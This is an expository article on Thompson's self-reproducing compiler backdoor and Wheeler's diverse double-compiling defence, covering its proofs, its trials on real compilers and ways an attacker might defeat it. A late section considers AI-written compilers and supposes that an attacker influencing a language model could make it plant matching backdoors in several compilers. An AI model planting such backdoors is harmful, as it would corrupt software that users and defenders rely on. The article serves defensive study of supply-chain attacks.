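Cohen suggested that defenders exploit this by writing a new login program and a new C compiler that work differently enough from the old ones to make their equivalence very hard to establish. If the "best AI program of the day" could not establish it in the time a compilation takes, the backdoor presumably could not either, and would not spread. This standard becomes harder to meet as AI programs get better at analysing code. Cohen added that defenders who knew exactly how the trigger worked could probably get around it quite simply. Without that knowledge, they have no direct way to tell whether their rewriting has worked.

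Ordinary maintenance can accidentally disable a backdoor. Wheeler calls this weakness "fragility" and describes several forms of it. A trigger may activate on the wrong program and risk exposing the attack, or it may fail to activate on the right one. A payload may stop working because the surrounding code has changed. If every trigger aimed at the compiler fails, the next rebuild produces a clean compiler. Thompson's version was very fragile because it depended on the exact wording of a few lines.

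Wheeler replies that an attacker can use many narrow triggers and payloads, targeting several parts of the compiler and planting backdoors in several other programs, such as login and the networking software. If some of them stop working, the attacker can use the remaining backdoors to get back into the system and install new triggers. Even a faulty payload may not reveal the attack, because programmers may mistake the result for a compiler bug and work around it, leaving the backdoor in place.

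How well this reply works depends on how long the backdoor has to last. Suppose, for illustration, that each trigger has a 90% chance of surviving each new release of the compiler, independently of the others. A single trigger then has about a 35% chance of surviving ten releases. With ten triggers, the chance that at least one survives is about 99% over ten releases, but only about 5% over 50. Extra triggers help the backdoor last longer, but an attacker who wants it to last for decades probably also needs to replace triggers that stop working. Real triggers are also not independent, since rewriting one part of the compiler could disable all the triggers aimed at that part.

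Every additional trigger and every return visit by an attacker makes discovery more likely, so Wheeler expects attackers to limit both and to concentrate on important compilers. But defenders cannot rely on the fragility of triggers as a check, because if a trigger fails silently, they do not learn that their compiler was corrupted or that it has since become clean.

### One shared dependency

Thompson drew the moral from his demonstration that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." The failure of the usual checks supports a narrower conclusion, that several clean results provide little more assurance than one, because one corrupted compiler can defeat all the checks at once. Source reviewers, and testers who choose their inputs from the source, assume that the suspect compiler translated the source correctly. People who rebuild a program use the same compiler to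 make their reference copy, and the self-regeneration test compares the compiler with its own output. Reading the executable with clean tools does not depend on the suspect compiler, but it takes an enormous amount of work.

Wheeler (2005) notes in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that the attack assumes only one compiler is available, and that an independent second compiler removes that assumption. The argument therefore does not prove that every check must fail.

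## Diverse double-compiling: the procedure and its proof

Diverse double-compiling (DDC) uses an independent compiler to rebuild a suspect compiler from its source, then checks whether the result is identical to the suspect executable. If they match and certain assumptions hold, the executable corresponds to its source. Wheeler named the method and worked it out in full, but parts of the idea are much older.

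### From removing a backdoor to detecting one

Steve Draper suggested a remedy in November 1984, the year Thompson's lecture appeared in print. According to Wheeler, Draper proposed writing a "paraphrase" compiler, which would do the same job with different code, or using a different compiler. Compiling once would remove the Trojan horse, and compiling a second time would produce a clean compiler. John McDermott developed the idea in 1988, noting that the alternative compiler could have fewer functions or contain a lot of code unrelated to compiling.

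These proposals give defenders a replacement for the suspect compiler, but they don't show whether the suspect compiler was corrupted. Every defender also has to rebuild the compiler before using it, and then trust the rebuilding process instead. Goerigk and two colleagues came close to proposing a test in 1997. They remarked that getting the same result from an independent implementation "might perhaps increase confidence", but they didn't explain what independence would mean or how much confidence a matching result would give.

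Henry Spencer described the test in a few sentences on an open source mailing list on November 23, 1998. He was inspired by an exercise for finding compiler defects, which McKeeman and colleagues published in 1970. Spencer did not pursue the idea and eventually forgot it, though others posted short versions of it. Lawrence Lee in 2000 and Lukasz Luzar in 2003 also described most of the procedure, but neither pointed out that the final result could be bit-for-bit identical to the original executable. That detail makes the test practical, because comparing two files is trivial, while deciding whether two different executables behave alike is extremely hard. In 2004 a contributor to the GCC mailing list knew of no ongoing effort to try it, and another guessed that everyone was hoping someone else was doing it.

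Wheeler's 2005 paper gave the first detailed account and the first public demonstration of diverse double-compiling. A January 2006 post on Schneier on Security drew attention to the paper and described the attack as one for which "everyone knows that there's no defense". The 2005 paper covered only compilers built from their own source. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation extended the method to other compilers, added formal proofs, and reported further trials, including one on a deliberately corrupted compiler.

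### Two compilations and a comparison

Suppose a supplier delivers a compiler's executable along with its source, and says which earlier compiler built it. Wheeler calls that earlier compiler the parent. The dissertation uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c_A | the executable under test |
| s_A | the source code that c_A supposedly came from |
| c_P | the parent, the executable that supposedly compiled s_A |
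| s_P | the source code of the parent |
| c_T | the trusted compiler |

If compile(s, c) stands for the executable that compiler c produces from source s, the supplier's claim is that c_A = compile(s_A, c_P). The testers then carry out three steps:

1. Stage 1: use the trusted compiler to build the parent's source, giving compile(s_P, c_T).
2. Stage 2: use the stage 1 executable to build the source of the compiler under test, giving compile(s_A, stage 1).
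3. Compare stage 2 with c_A, bit for bit.

The testers never run c_A during the two stages, so a backdoor in it cannot execute. They only compare its bytes with the result.

The parent is often an earlier version of the same compiler. *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* reports that the Go developers build each version of their compiler with an earlier release, so version 1.5 can build version 1.6. To test version 1.6, s_A would be its own source and s_P the source of version 1.5. Suppliers also often build a compiler with itself before releasing it, so that the released executable benefits from its own latest optimizations. In that case s_P and s_A are the same, and both stages compile the same source. The general form also covers compilers that build each other, such as a Java compiler written in C and a C compiler written in Java.

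Wheeler recommends repeating the supplier's own build before starting diverse double-compiling, to check whether it reproduces c_A. When s_P = s_A, this is the self-regeneration test. A corrupted compiler can pass this check, but it is a useful control because a more complicated process is unlikely to reproduce c_A if the supplier's own process cannot. Wheeler found that repeated builds often failed because many organizations do not record everything that affected the original build.

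### Why different compilers lead to identical bytes

Diverse double-compiling does not require two different compilers to produce the same executable from the same source, which they almost never do. Many people think it does, and Wheeler complains in *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that this misconception is especially hard to correct. The stage 1 executable should look quite different from c_P, even though both come from s_P.

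A compiler's executable depends on which compiler built it, but its output when it compiles another program depends on its own source code, which specifies how it translates. The stage 1 executable and an uncorrupted c_P therefore contain different bytes but behave alike, as two correct builds of the 2+2 program do. Given s_A as input, both should write the same executable, bit for bit.

The two compilers can run on different processors. In an example from Wheeler's 2005 paper, the suspect compiler produces code for x86 processors and the trusted compiler produces code for Motorola's 68K family. The stage 1 executable then runs only on a 68K machine, but it produces x86 code, as its source specifies, so the stage 2 executable can still be identical to the suspect one.

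A misprint in the same paper may have added to the confusion. One sentence says that the test succeeds if the stage 2, suspect and stage 1 executables are all identical, which is the misconception. Wheeler has since explained that the sentence should have listed the output of the self-regeneration test instead of the stage 1 executable.

Because DDC starts from a trusted compiler rather than the suspect one, it can detect backdoors that the self-regeneration test misses. If the source is clean and the trusted compiler translates it accurately, the stage 2 executable is the clean reference copy that the defenders lacked.

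### Thompson's compiler as an illustration

Thompson's backdoor can illustrate how the test should work. The following hypothetical example combines the file sizes from Cox's run in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* with an imagined trusted compiler that accepts the early form of C used in the sixth edition of Unix and produces programs for that system.

The executable under test, c_A, is the corrupted 12,918-byte compiler. Its claimed source is the clean file cc.c, which serves as both s_A and s_P.

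| Step | Compiler used | Source compiled | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| self-regeneration test | c_A | cc.c | 12,918 bytes, identical to c_A |
| stage 1 | c_T | cc.c | a clean compiler whose size depends on c_T |
| stage 2 | stage 1 | cc.c | 10,724 bytes, different from c_A |

In stage 1, a compiler with no trigger for cc.c compiles it, so the resulting executable has no backdoor. When that executable compiles cc.c again, it should produce the 10,724-byte clean program that Cox obtained from the clean compiler. The mismatch with the backdoored compiler is obvious from the file sizes alone, and the testers could then compare the two files to find the extra code.

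The example assumes that the assembler, linker, libraries, operating system and file comparison program are uncompromised. It also assumes this of the installed back end, because the program built from cc.c calls a separate back end to do the translation, and the stage 1 executable would call the one already on the system.

If an attacker had corrupted the back end instead, the back end could insert the same code into cc during stage 2 as it had inserted into the cc under test. The two files would match, and the testers would miss the backdoor. To prevent this, they would have to treat the back end as part of the compiler under test and rebuild it from source with the trusted compiler as well. Wheeler notes that testers can extend this to all the software on a machine, including the operating system, if they have all the source.

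### What the three proofs establish

Wheeler originally planned one proof but found that he needed three. Early versions written by hand were hard to check, especially once they had to allow for different computers at different stages. The program prover9 found the final versions. It works in first-order logic, a formal language for statements such as "all men are mortal". Given some assumptions and a goal, it also assumes the goal is false and searches for a contradiction.

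A separate program, ivy, then checked each step. Another program, mace4, showed that each proof's assumptions are consistent by finding a case where all of them are true. This matters because any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions. These checks make it very likely that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but people still have to judge whether the assumptions are true of a particular compiler and test.

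**A match shows correspondence.** The central proof uses five assumptions, three of which are definitions. The other two are that the trusted compiler translates s_P accurately, and that s_P describes a compiler that translates s_A accurately. The argument is short:

1. Stage 1 is an accurate translation of s_P, so it is a compiler that translates s_A accurately.
2. Stage 2 is what that compiler produces from s_A, so stage 2 corresponds to s_A.
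3. If c_A is identical to stage 2, then c_A also corresponds to s_A.

The proof doesn't depend on who built c_A or how. Even an executable from a known attacker corresponds to s_A if it has the same bits as stage 2. But an executable can correspond to s_A without matching stage 2, for example if someone adds unused bytes to the end of a clean one.

**An honest build gives a match.** The central proof would have little practical value if clean compilers usually failed the comparison. The next proof shows that under normal conditions c_A and stage 2 are always identical. It needs nine assumptions, including these four:

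- The trusted compiler translates s_P accurately.
- The parent executable, c_P, corresponds to s_P.
- The supplier really did produce c_A by compiling s_A with c_P.
- The program that s_P describes is deterministic and portable when it compiles s_A.

A portable program gives the same output for the same input across the systems involved. Since c_P and stage 1 both correspond to s_P, they must then produce the same executable from s_A. The executable from c_P is c_A, and the one from stage 1 is stage 2.

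Wheeler illustrates portability with a C program that reads a number and adds one. Any sound build of the program must print 6 when given 5, but two sound builds may print different results when given 2,147,483,648, because C guarantees only a 16-bit range for `int`. A compiler can use non-portable features like this and still pass, as long as they do not affect its output when it compiles s_A.

This proof does not assume that s_P describes a compiler that translates s_A correctly. If s_P contains a bug that affects the translation of s_A, c_P and stage 1 both have the bug, and their outputs still match. The match then does not establish correspondence, because one of the central proof's assumptions is false. A reviewer can still find the bug in s_P.

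The last proof supports the assumption that the parent compiler, c_P, corresponds to its source, s_P. It shows that this holds if an earlier compiler, the grandparent, produced c_P by translating s_P accurately. Wheeler keeps this proof separate because a grandparent need not exist, since someone could have translated s_P into machine code by hand.

Testers learn much less from a mismatch than from a match. An honest build must match when all nine assumptions hold, so a mismatch shows that at least one of them is false, but not which one. The cause could be a backdoor in c_A or c_P, a missing build option, a random choice made during compilation, or a bug in the trusted compiler. Wheeler's trials on real compilers produced mismatches with innocent causes, so testers have to investigate a mismatch before they can call it an attack.

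### The assumptions in practice

Some failed assumptions lead to false alarms, and others could hide a backdoor:

| What must hold | Example of a failure | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| c_T translates s_P accurately | c_T has a bug, or a trigger for s_P | a bug usually causes a mismatch, but a suitable payload can cause a false match |
| s_P describes a compiler that translates s_A accurately | the parent's source contains a relevant bug | a match without correspondence |
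| the parent compiler is deterministic and portable on s_A | the output contains the current time | a mismatch for a clean compiler |
| the supplier built c_A as claimed, with an honest parent | someone replaced c_A with a corrupted version | a mismatch, as intended |
| the computers and software used in both stages are honest | the operating system alters a file | a mismatch or a false match |
| the testers obtain c_A, s_A and s_P honestly | a corrupted copying program supplies a clean file in place of c_A | a false match |
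| the comparison is honest | the comparison program always reports a match | a false match |

The parent compiler must be deterministic, but the trusted compiler may produce different bytes each time it builds s_P, as long as the resulting program behaves correctly. GCC's output can vary because it sometimes uses random numbers, though users can fix the seed. Some Java compilers order parts of their output by memory addresses, which can change between runs. Wheeler suggests checking for such variation by compiling the same file twice with the same options and comparing the results. Most compiler developers want identical results anyway, because a compiler whose output varies is hard to debug.

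Wheeler uses "trusted" narrowly, to mean justified confidence that a program has no triggers or payloads that would affect this particular test. The trusted compiler can be slow and full of bugs, and it can even plant backdoors in other programs, as long as it translates s_P accurately. It only has to support the parts of the programming language that s_P uses. Testers may have to edit the build instructions to call the trusted compiler instead of the original. Wheeler counts this editing as part of c_T, so the person doing it has to be trusted too.

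A formal proof about the trusted compiler's executable and the systems it runs on could justify this confidence, but such proofs are difficult for the compilers that industry uses. Testers could also apply DDC to the trusted compiler, but this would require another trusted compiler, and eventually they would have to rely on something other than DDC.

Wheeler's usual answer is diversity. Ideally, the trusted compiler shares no code with the suspect one and was never built with it. An old compiler is a good choice because its developers are unlikely to have planted a trigger for a compiler that did not exist yet. Testers must be sure that their copy is old, however, and the original disks are better evidence of that than a recent download. They can also use a different processor and operating system. Following Draper's and McDermott's proposals, they can rename variables or reorder statements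 in s_P before stage 1, which makes s_P less likely to activate a hidden trigger.

### Why not always use the trusted compiler?

Testers who have a compiler they trust may still not want to use it for everything, partly because it may be slow, lack useful features, produce code for the wrong processor or have an unsuitable licence. These weaknesses do not matter in DDC, and simplicity is an advantage, because a small compiler with few optimizations is easier to verify. Wheeler suggests that an organization could keep a secret compiler just for these checks, which would make it very hard for an attacker to prepare for them.

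DDC is also more secure than using c_T to build every new version of c_A, which an organization could do even if c_T were unsuitable for other work. That approach would depend entirely on c_T, so the organization would have to protect it perfectly. If an attacker ever corrupted c_T, later versions of c_A could be corrupted too, and no independent check would reveal it. DDC compares the supplier's build with one produced using c_T, so an attacker has to corrupt both the supplier's build and c_T to get a backdoor through.

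*Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* adds that testers do not need to know which of the two compilers might have a backdoor. If the final results are identical, either both are clean or both have the same backdoor.

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of corrupting any given compiler, independently of the others. An organization that builds everything with one trusted compiler runs a 1% risk. With DDC, the chance that the attacker has corrupted both compilers is 0.01%, and to escape detection the two corruptions would also have to produce identical executables. The real figures are unknown, and the chances are not independent if the compilers share code or maintainers. Testers can repeat DDC with more compilers, and Wheeler notes that they can choose these after the attack, when the attacker can no longer plan for them.

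### Programs that fail together

The argument from diversity resembles the older idea of N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately. The versions run side by side, and if their outputs differ, the system uses the majority output. This works best if the versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested for independence in an experiment published in 1986, using programs that different developers had written to the same specification. They ran the programs on a million test inputs. This corresponds to about twenty years of use if each input represents an unusual event and one such event occurs every ten minutes.

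Knight and Leveson found that when one program failed on an input, another was more likely to fail on the same input than if their failures were independent. A likely reason is that some parts of a specification are harder than others, so different programmers make mistakes in the same places. The result seems to threaten DDC, which also relies on separately written programs. Jeff Offutt, a member of Wheeler's dissertation committee, asked about the connection. Another member, Paul Ammann, had written one of the programs in the experiment.

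Wheeler replies that DDC is meant to detect a different kind of failure. Knight and Leveson's programmers were all trying to meet the same specification and sometimes made similar mistakes. A corrupted compiler, by contrast, is designed to do something that its source does not specify. Two teams might both mishandle a difficult rule about numbers, but they are extremely unlikely to both accidentally write code that recognizes the login program, adds a secret password and copies itself into the next compiler.

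N-version programming also requires the programs to agree on every input they might receive, whereas in DDC only s_P and s_A matter. The trusted compiler could disagree with the supplier's compiler about thousands of other programs without affecting the result.

Wheeler grants that Knight and Leveson's finding applies in one case, where the original compiler and the trusted compiler both mistranslate s_P or s_A in ways that happen to produce the same final result. DDC would then report a match and miss the error. The finding suggests that this is somewhat more likely than it would be if errors were independent, but Wheeler still expects it to be rare in mature compilers, which usually have to pass large test suites and compile themselves correctly.

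This concession limits what DDC can establish about accidental errors but barely weakens it as a test for self-reproducing backdoors. The experiment does not address the more serious possibility that somebody deliberately corrupts both compilers. Wheeler excludes that case by definition, since a compiler with a relevant payload does not count as trusted. His reply to Knight and Leveson therefore depends on how well testers can justify their choice of trusted compiler.

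## What diverse double-compiling found on real compilers, and what a match leaves open

Wheeler tried diverse double-compiling on four compilers: a small C compiler called tcc, Goerigk's pair of Lisp compilers, and GCC. The deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler failed the comparison, as it should have. Both C compilers also failed at first, for reasons unrelated to any attack.

### tcc and two harmless faults

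Wheeler chose Fabrice Bellard's Tiny C Compiler (tcc) because it was small, fast, open source and easy to build with another compiler. He used GCC to build version 0.9.20, then moved up release by release to 0.9.22, having each new version compile itself. This gave him an executable he had good reason to think was clean. He then checked whether DDC, with GCC as the trusted compiler, would reproduce it from the source.

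The self-regeneration test succeeded, but DDC produced a mismatch. After much work, Wheeler traced it to two faults in tcc.

One fault affected how tcc stores numbers inside machine instructions. An x86 processor accepts such a number in four bytes, or in one byte if it lies between −128 and 127. tcc tests whether one byte is enough by cutting the number down to one byte and checking whether its value has changed. For a negative number such as −36, this test works only if the program restores the minus sign when it widens the byte again, a step called sign extension. Version 0.9.22 left out that step when it compiled the test in its own source. A tcc built by GCC therefore stored −36 in one byte, while a tcc built by tcc needlessly used four. The resulting instructions had different lengths but did the same thing. The defect was already on tcc's to-do list, but Wheeler found the entry only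 after tracking down the problem himself.

The other fault was that tcc reserved 12 bytes for a high-precision number that needs only 10 and left the last two uninitialized. When tcc compiled a line of its own source containing the number 0.0, those two bytes could hold anything. The GCC-built tcc wrote 11 zero bytes and one stray value, while the self-built tcc wrote 12 zero bytes. The difference doesn't affect how programs run, but it is enough to make a bit-for-bit comparison fail.

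Wheeler changed the source to avoid both faults, and DDC then reproduced the compiler and its supporting library exactly. To check the original 0.9.22 as well, he treated it as a later version of the patched compiler, inspected the few lines that differed, and compiled once more.

The sign-extension fault resembles an accidental trusting trust attack. The self-built tcc did not do what its source specified, yet it passed the self-regeneration test and reproduced the fault whenever it rebuilt itself. *Debootstrapping without Archeology* (2022), a paper about the OCaml compiler, reports that bugs occasionally survive this way, through the executables that developers use to build the next compiler.

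The trial was weak evidence that tcc had no backdoor, because GCC both started the chain of tcc versions and served as the trusted compiler. A GCC backdoor that targeted tcc could have entered both sides of the comparison, and the two sides would still have matched.

### A compiler known to be malicious

Daniel Menascé, a member of Wheeler's dissertation committee, asked for a demonstration on a malicious compiler. Wheeler used Goerigk's two compilers, one clean and one corrupt, which both pass the self-regeneration test. His trusted compiler was GNU Clisp, an existing Lisp system. The stage 2 executable was identical to the clean compiler and different from the corrupt one.

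Wheeler then ran a standard file-comparison tool, which showed that the corrupt compiler had about 270 lines that the DDC result lacked. The first added function, LOGIN-SOURCE, contains the text of the login program, and the next, COMPILER-SOURCE, contains the text of the compiler. Later code compares each program the compiler receives with these two texts. Wheeler comments that no compiler should look for the login program in particular.

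The listing also shows how the corrupt compiler copies itself. It stores its own source with the number 2000 wherever that source should be inserted, much as Thompson used a percent sign, and replaces the number when it needs a complete copy. The code that searches for 2000 writes it as 1999 + 1 so that it does not replace part of itself.

Goerigk's function names made the mismatch easy to explain. A real attacker would choose less revealing names, or none, but the comparison would still show a mismatch because it does not require anyone to understand the code.

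### GCC and the missing details

Wheeler chose GCC to show that the method works on a large, widely used compiler. His colleague Aaron Hatcher first tried to reproduce the GCC executable that came with Fedora, a Linux distribution. Hatcher had help from Jakub Jelinek of Red Hat but failed because the Fedora project had not recorded everything that went into the build. Wheeler therefore built his own GCC to test.

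Wheeler chose version 11.0 of icc, Intel's compiler, as the trusted compiler. It comes from a different organization than GCC, and Intel would risk a serious copyright case if it had copied much of GCC's code into a proprietary product. icc could not easily compile the three newer versions of GCC that Wheeler tried, and Fedora's GCC could not compile GCC 3.1.1. He settled on GCC 3.0.4, which both could compile.

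Three problems stood in the way of a match:

- GCC's build process writes the full path of the working directory into the executable. Both builds had to use the same path, "/home/dwheeler/thesis/work".
- The build instructions used a standard Unix tool, `tail`, in an old form that newer versions reject. Wheeler had to change a setting to restore the old behaviour.
- GCC did not completely rebuild itself, although its documentation said that it did. The build process found an existing compiled copy of a library called libiberty and reused it instead of compiling it again.

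The library problem took a very long time to find. The build did not recompile the library, so the finished compiler mixed code from two compilers. The executable under test contained a library built by Fedora's GCC, while the DDC result contained one built by icc. Once Wheeler forced the build to recompile the library, all seven files of the C compiler matched, about 7.9 million bytes in total. He excluded the assembler, the linker, the standard C library and the operating system from the check.

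None of these trials tested a compiler as users received it. Wheeler built both C compilers himself, and the Lisp compilers were research examples. The trials show that DDC can work on real compilers and expose a real trusting trust attack, but they provide little evidence of how common such attacks are.

### Explaining an innocent mismatch

Both C compilers were clean as far as anyone knows, and both failed their first comparison. If this is typical, almost every mismatch will have a harmless cause. Suppose one compiler in 1,000 has a backdoor, and half of the clean ones fail at first. Testers who check 1,000 compilers will see about 500 mismatches, only one of them caused by a backdoor.

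Each mismatch can take weeks to explain, and testers who have found many innocent causes may start to assume the next mismatch is innocent too. An attacker could exploit this by making a backdoor look like a build error.

The safest response to a mismatch is to remove the cause of each difference and repeat the test until the files match, as Wheeler did. The alternative is to argue that a small difference has no effect and accept it, but Wheeler warns that this can be extremely difficult to argue when an adversary may have designed the difference.

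Wheeler advises compiler developers to reduce false alarms by running the bootstrap test, initializing all data and recording every detail of a build. He also describes work by Christophe Rhodes on Steel Bank Common Lisp, whose developers wanted its build to produce identical bits whichever Lisp compiler they started from. Rhodes was looking for hidden bugs rather than attacks. Differences between the builds came from choices the language leaves open, such as the order in which a function returns a set's members or how a sorting function arranges tied items. The developers had to remove these differences one at a time.

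### Later uses

The best-known later use of diverse double-compiling (DDC) was on GNU Mes, a small C compiler and Scheme interpreter used to start building a whole operating system from source. Reproducible Builds (2019), a project that promotes builds anyone can repeat exactly, reported that developers from three Linux distributions, GNU Guix, Nix and Debian, ran the test at its summit in Marrakesh. Each built Mes with a different major version of GCC. They then used each resulting compiler to build Mes again, and the final executables were identical. Later work with tcc also produced the same bits. When Wheeler heard about the Mes rebuild in 2020, he called it "definitely" an application of DDC, in a message quoted in *GNU Mes rebuild is definitely an application of DDC!* (Cascadian, 2020).

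Wheeler believes this was the first publicly acknowledged use on a real executable apart from his own. He also notes that the three original tests all used GCC, and that the distributions shared many components, including the Linux kernel and the standard C library. A backdoor that had been in GCC for many versions might have affected all three.

In a 2018 University of Oslo thesis, *Improving Trust in Software through Diverse Double-Compiling and Reproducible Builds*, Yrjan Skrimstad put a self-reproducing backdoor into the Go compiler and exposed it by starting from three different compilers. If one of the three results differs from the other two, testers have a hint about where to look first. Wheeler also lists a 2023 master's thesis by Niklas Rosencrantz that uses DDC against a trusting trust attack in a hypothetical bitcoin theft.

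For Rust, the obvious second compiler is mrustc, a minimal compiler that lacks many features of the official one, rustc. In a reader comment on LWN's *Compiling Rust with GCC* (2022), a developer writing as mjg59 argued that mrustc is good enough for DDC, unless something in its own history has the same backdoor as rustc. Another commenter, farnz (2022), explained that the missing features do not matter because a bug-free mrustc would still translate valid programs correctly, and its main fault would be accepting some invalid ones as well. Neither commenter reported the result of an actual check.

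A more recent example is Helix, a programming language developed solely by Anthony DeMarco of Questeria. *Nine rungs from 299 bytes to a compiler* (2026) reports that Helix's first compiler is identical whether the build relies on GCC or on a separate chain of small programs that starts from 299 hand-written bytes. The double-compiling check covers only one step of that chain. The project lists the operating system, the processor and the source of an early compiler among the things users must still trust. The project also says that nobody unconnected with the author has yet reproduced the result, although trying takes only a single command.

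DDC has not become a routine part of building software. In 2023, Cascadian wrote in *GNU Mes 0.25 released* of looking forward, "with a long view", to a build process that includes DDC from the start.

### What a match leaves open

If DDC's assumptions hold, a match shows that an executable corresponds to its source, but not that the source is harmless. If someone wrote a backdoor openly into the source, DDC would still produce a match. Wheeler gives a milder example of something DDC is not designed to catch. In 2016, programmers discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was adding calls to a usage-tracking function to the programs it compiled.

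People therefore still have to read the source of both the compiler under test and its parent. An attacker can try to mislead them with code that looks innocent but does something malicious, and winning entries in contests for such code show that skilled programmers can write it. Wheeler suggests some defences, such as automatically reformatting the code before review, which undoes tricks that rely on misleading layout.

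A match also doesn't show that the compiler is correct. If the source contains a mistake, a matching executable contains it too, and an attacker can use such mistakes without modifying the compiler. Wheeler cites a 2015 demonstration in which Scott Bauer, Pascal Cuoq and John Regehr wrote innocent-looking code that an existing compiler bug turned into a backdoor in `sudo`, a program that gives users administrator rights on Unix systems. Reviewers would have had to know about the compiler bug to see the danger in the altered source.

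A match applies only to the file that the testers compared, which may not be the file that runs. Carlo Graziani, a reader of Schneier on Security, pointed out that a malicious build process could produce two compilers, leave the clean one where testers expect to find it, and install the backdoored one. An operating system could also show a clean file to anyone who reads it but run a different one. Testers can defend against this by switching the machine off and reading its disk from another computer. They can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file they checked, so that others can check their own copies against it.

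A DDC result also applies only to the version tested, so it gives no protection if an attacker later puts a backdoor into the source for a single release. Wheeler considers it safest to repeat DDC for every release before anyone compiles other software with that release. If that costs too much, he suggests testing at unpredictable times.

### How an attacker could defeat the check

The central result is a formal proof, so an attacker can escape detection only by making one of its assumptions false. Wheeler considers several ways to do this.

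The proof assumes that the stage 2 file is the output of the second compilation. An attacker who controlled the test machine could replace that file with a copy of the suspect compiler after both compilations finished. Testers can make this harder by using an isolated machine, built from reliable disks, that runs nothing else.

The testers also assume that the source they review is the source they compile. A corrupted system could show reviewers a clean version of a file that contains malicious code. Reading or printing the source on a separate system avoids this.

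An attacker's most promising target is the assumption that the trusted compiler has no relevant trigger or payload. The attacker could corrupt that compiler as well, but it would then have to produce exactly the same final bits. Wheeler replies that the attacker usually doesn't know which compiler the defenders will use, especially if they choose it afterwards or keep it secret. To be safe, the attacker would have to corrupt every likely candidate and make each one recognize all the others. With ten compilers, each of the ten executables must respond correctly to ten different source texts, which makes 100 combinations. The defender has to protect only the few compilers used in the test, whereas in most computer security problems the defender has to protect many things against an attacker who needs only one weakness.

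This reply is convincing when defenders have many compilers to choose from, but they often have only a few. Wheeler examined several before choosing icc for the GCC trial, and even icc failed on three versions of GCC. An attacker could run the same experiments and find the same few candidates. Less popular languages may have only one alternative compiler, or none. The secret compiler avoids this problem, but until recently few organizations could have afforded to write one for a single test.

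### When two compilers agree

A match cannot rule out that both compilers contain the same corruption, so it is more reassuring when they are unlikely to share one.

Several readers of Schneier on Security raised this objection in 2006. One asked what would happen if both compilers had once been compiled with the same earlier compiler, which is an ordinary way to start a new one. Another, Andrew Prock, argued that someone facing such a sophisticated attacker might struggle to find an independent compiler.

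The earlier example, in which each compiler has a 1% chance of being corrupted, assumed that the corruptions are independent. Suppose instead that one corruption in ten comes from a shared cause, such as a common ancestor, that affects every compiler in the test in the same way. Each compiler still has a 1% chance of being corrupted, but the chance that all of them are corrupted changes considerably:

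| Number of compilers | Independent corruption | One corruption in ten from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | about 0.11% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | about 0.10% |

Each extra compiler makes the risk 100 times smaller if corruption is independent, but a shared cause keeps the risk at 0.1% or higher however many compilers the testers add, because that is the chance of the shared cause itself. A shared cause is also more dangerous than the table suggests, because it can plant the same backdoor in both compilers and so produce a match. Two separate attackers would probably plant different backdoors, which would produce a mismatch.

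These numbers are invented, but they suggest that testers who already have two compilers should look for one with a different history before adding another from the same family. In the Mes tests, for example, the later build with tcc probably added more than another version of GCC would have, though how much it added depends on which compiler built that copy of tcc.

### Compilers written by AI agents

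Writing a private second compiler, as Wheeler suggested, became much cheaper in 2026. Slashdot's *Sixteen AI Agents Built a C Compiler From Scratch* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, in which 16 copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a C compiler for two weeks at a cost of about $20,000. The resulting 100,000 lines of Rust could build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor and passed 99% of a demanding set of tests written for GCC.

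In *Claude's C Compiler*, Regehr (2026), a computer scientist who specializes in testing compilers, examined that compiler. In early tests, it silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one random program generator and 5 of 101 from another. Regehr found 11 bugs and had a different AI system, OpenAI's Codex, fix them. After the fixes, about 200,000 programs from each generator produced no further errors. For comparison, he quotes the programmer George Necula, who expected to spend two weeks on the part of a tool that reads C and was still fixing bugs a year later.

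Regehr was testing the compiler for correctness, not using it to check another one. His results are still encouraging for DDC, where the trusted compiler has to translate only one program correctly.

Some evidence suggests that the code is not simply a copy of an existing compiler. Derek Jones, who has written several industrial compilers, searched for comments copied from other programs and found no matches. In *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), he also judged the style to be unlike a human compiler writer's.

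But new source code does not make a compiler fully independent. There are at least four ways in which an AI-written compiler could share a fault with the compiler it is meant to check:

- **The tools that build it.** Carlini's compiler is written in Rust, so its executable comes from an existing Rust compiler with a long history of its own. A backdoor there could affect the new compiler even if every line of its source is clean.
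- **Training data.** Regehr notes that Codex learned from a collection of text that included many C compilers. Jones, in *An LLM generated C compiler* (2026), reports that Carlini's compiler is very poor at detecting meaningless C programs, and attributes this to training on public code that rarely contains such errors. Other compilers written by similar models may have the same weakness.
- **The reference compiler.** When all 16 agents got stuck on the same problem, Carlini used GCC to compile most of the Linux kernel and the new compiler for the rest, as *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) describes. Agents that use GCC as their standard of correctness may learn to reproduce its mistakes.
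- **The model itself.** An attacker who could influence a widely used model might get it to plant matching backdoors in several compilers. If the same model also helped to build or release the compiler under test, both sides of the comparison could depend on it.

Training data and the reference compiler mainly make accidental errors harder to detect, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A model that copies GCC's handling of a difficult rule is unlikely to copy a hidden backdoor, because a backdoor in an executable does not appear in the source the model learned from, and compiling ordinary programs for comparison does not trigger it. The build tools and the model matter more, because an attacker could use either to corrupt both compilers.

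An AI-written compiler is therefore a useful second compiler against an old backdoor in GCC, provided that the tools used to build it are unconnected to the suspect compiler. It is much less useful against an attacker who can influence the model that writes it. Testers could reduce that risk by having models from different companies write separate compilers, but models that learned from much of the same public code may not be independent either. Helix's developer already applies a similar idea to reviewing, citing four reviews by ChatGPT as the work of a reviewer "of a different model lineage". How much such reviews add depends on whether different models miss different problems.

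Wheeler's definition also requires justified confidence in the trusted compiler, and reading its 100,000 lines of code is a lot of work. Regehr wrote that he did not care to try to understand the code. Random tests can support confidence in the compiler's ordinary behaviour, but they are no more likely to find a hidden trigger in it than in any other compiler.

### How much "fully" means

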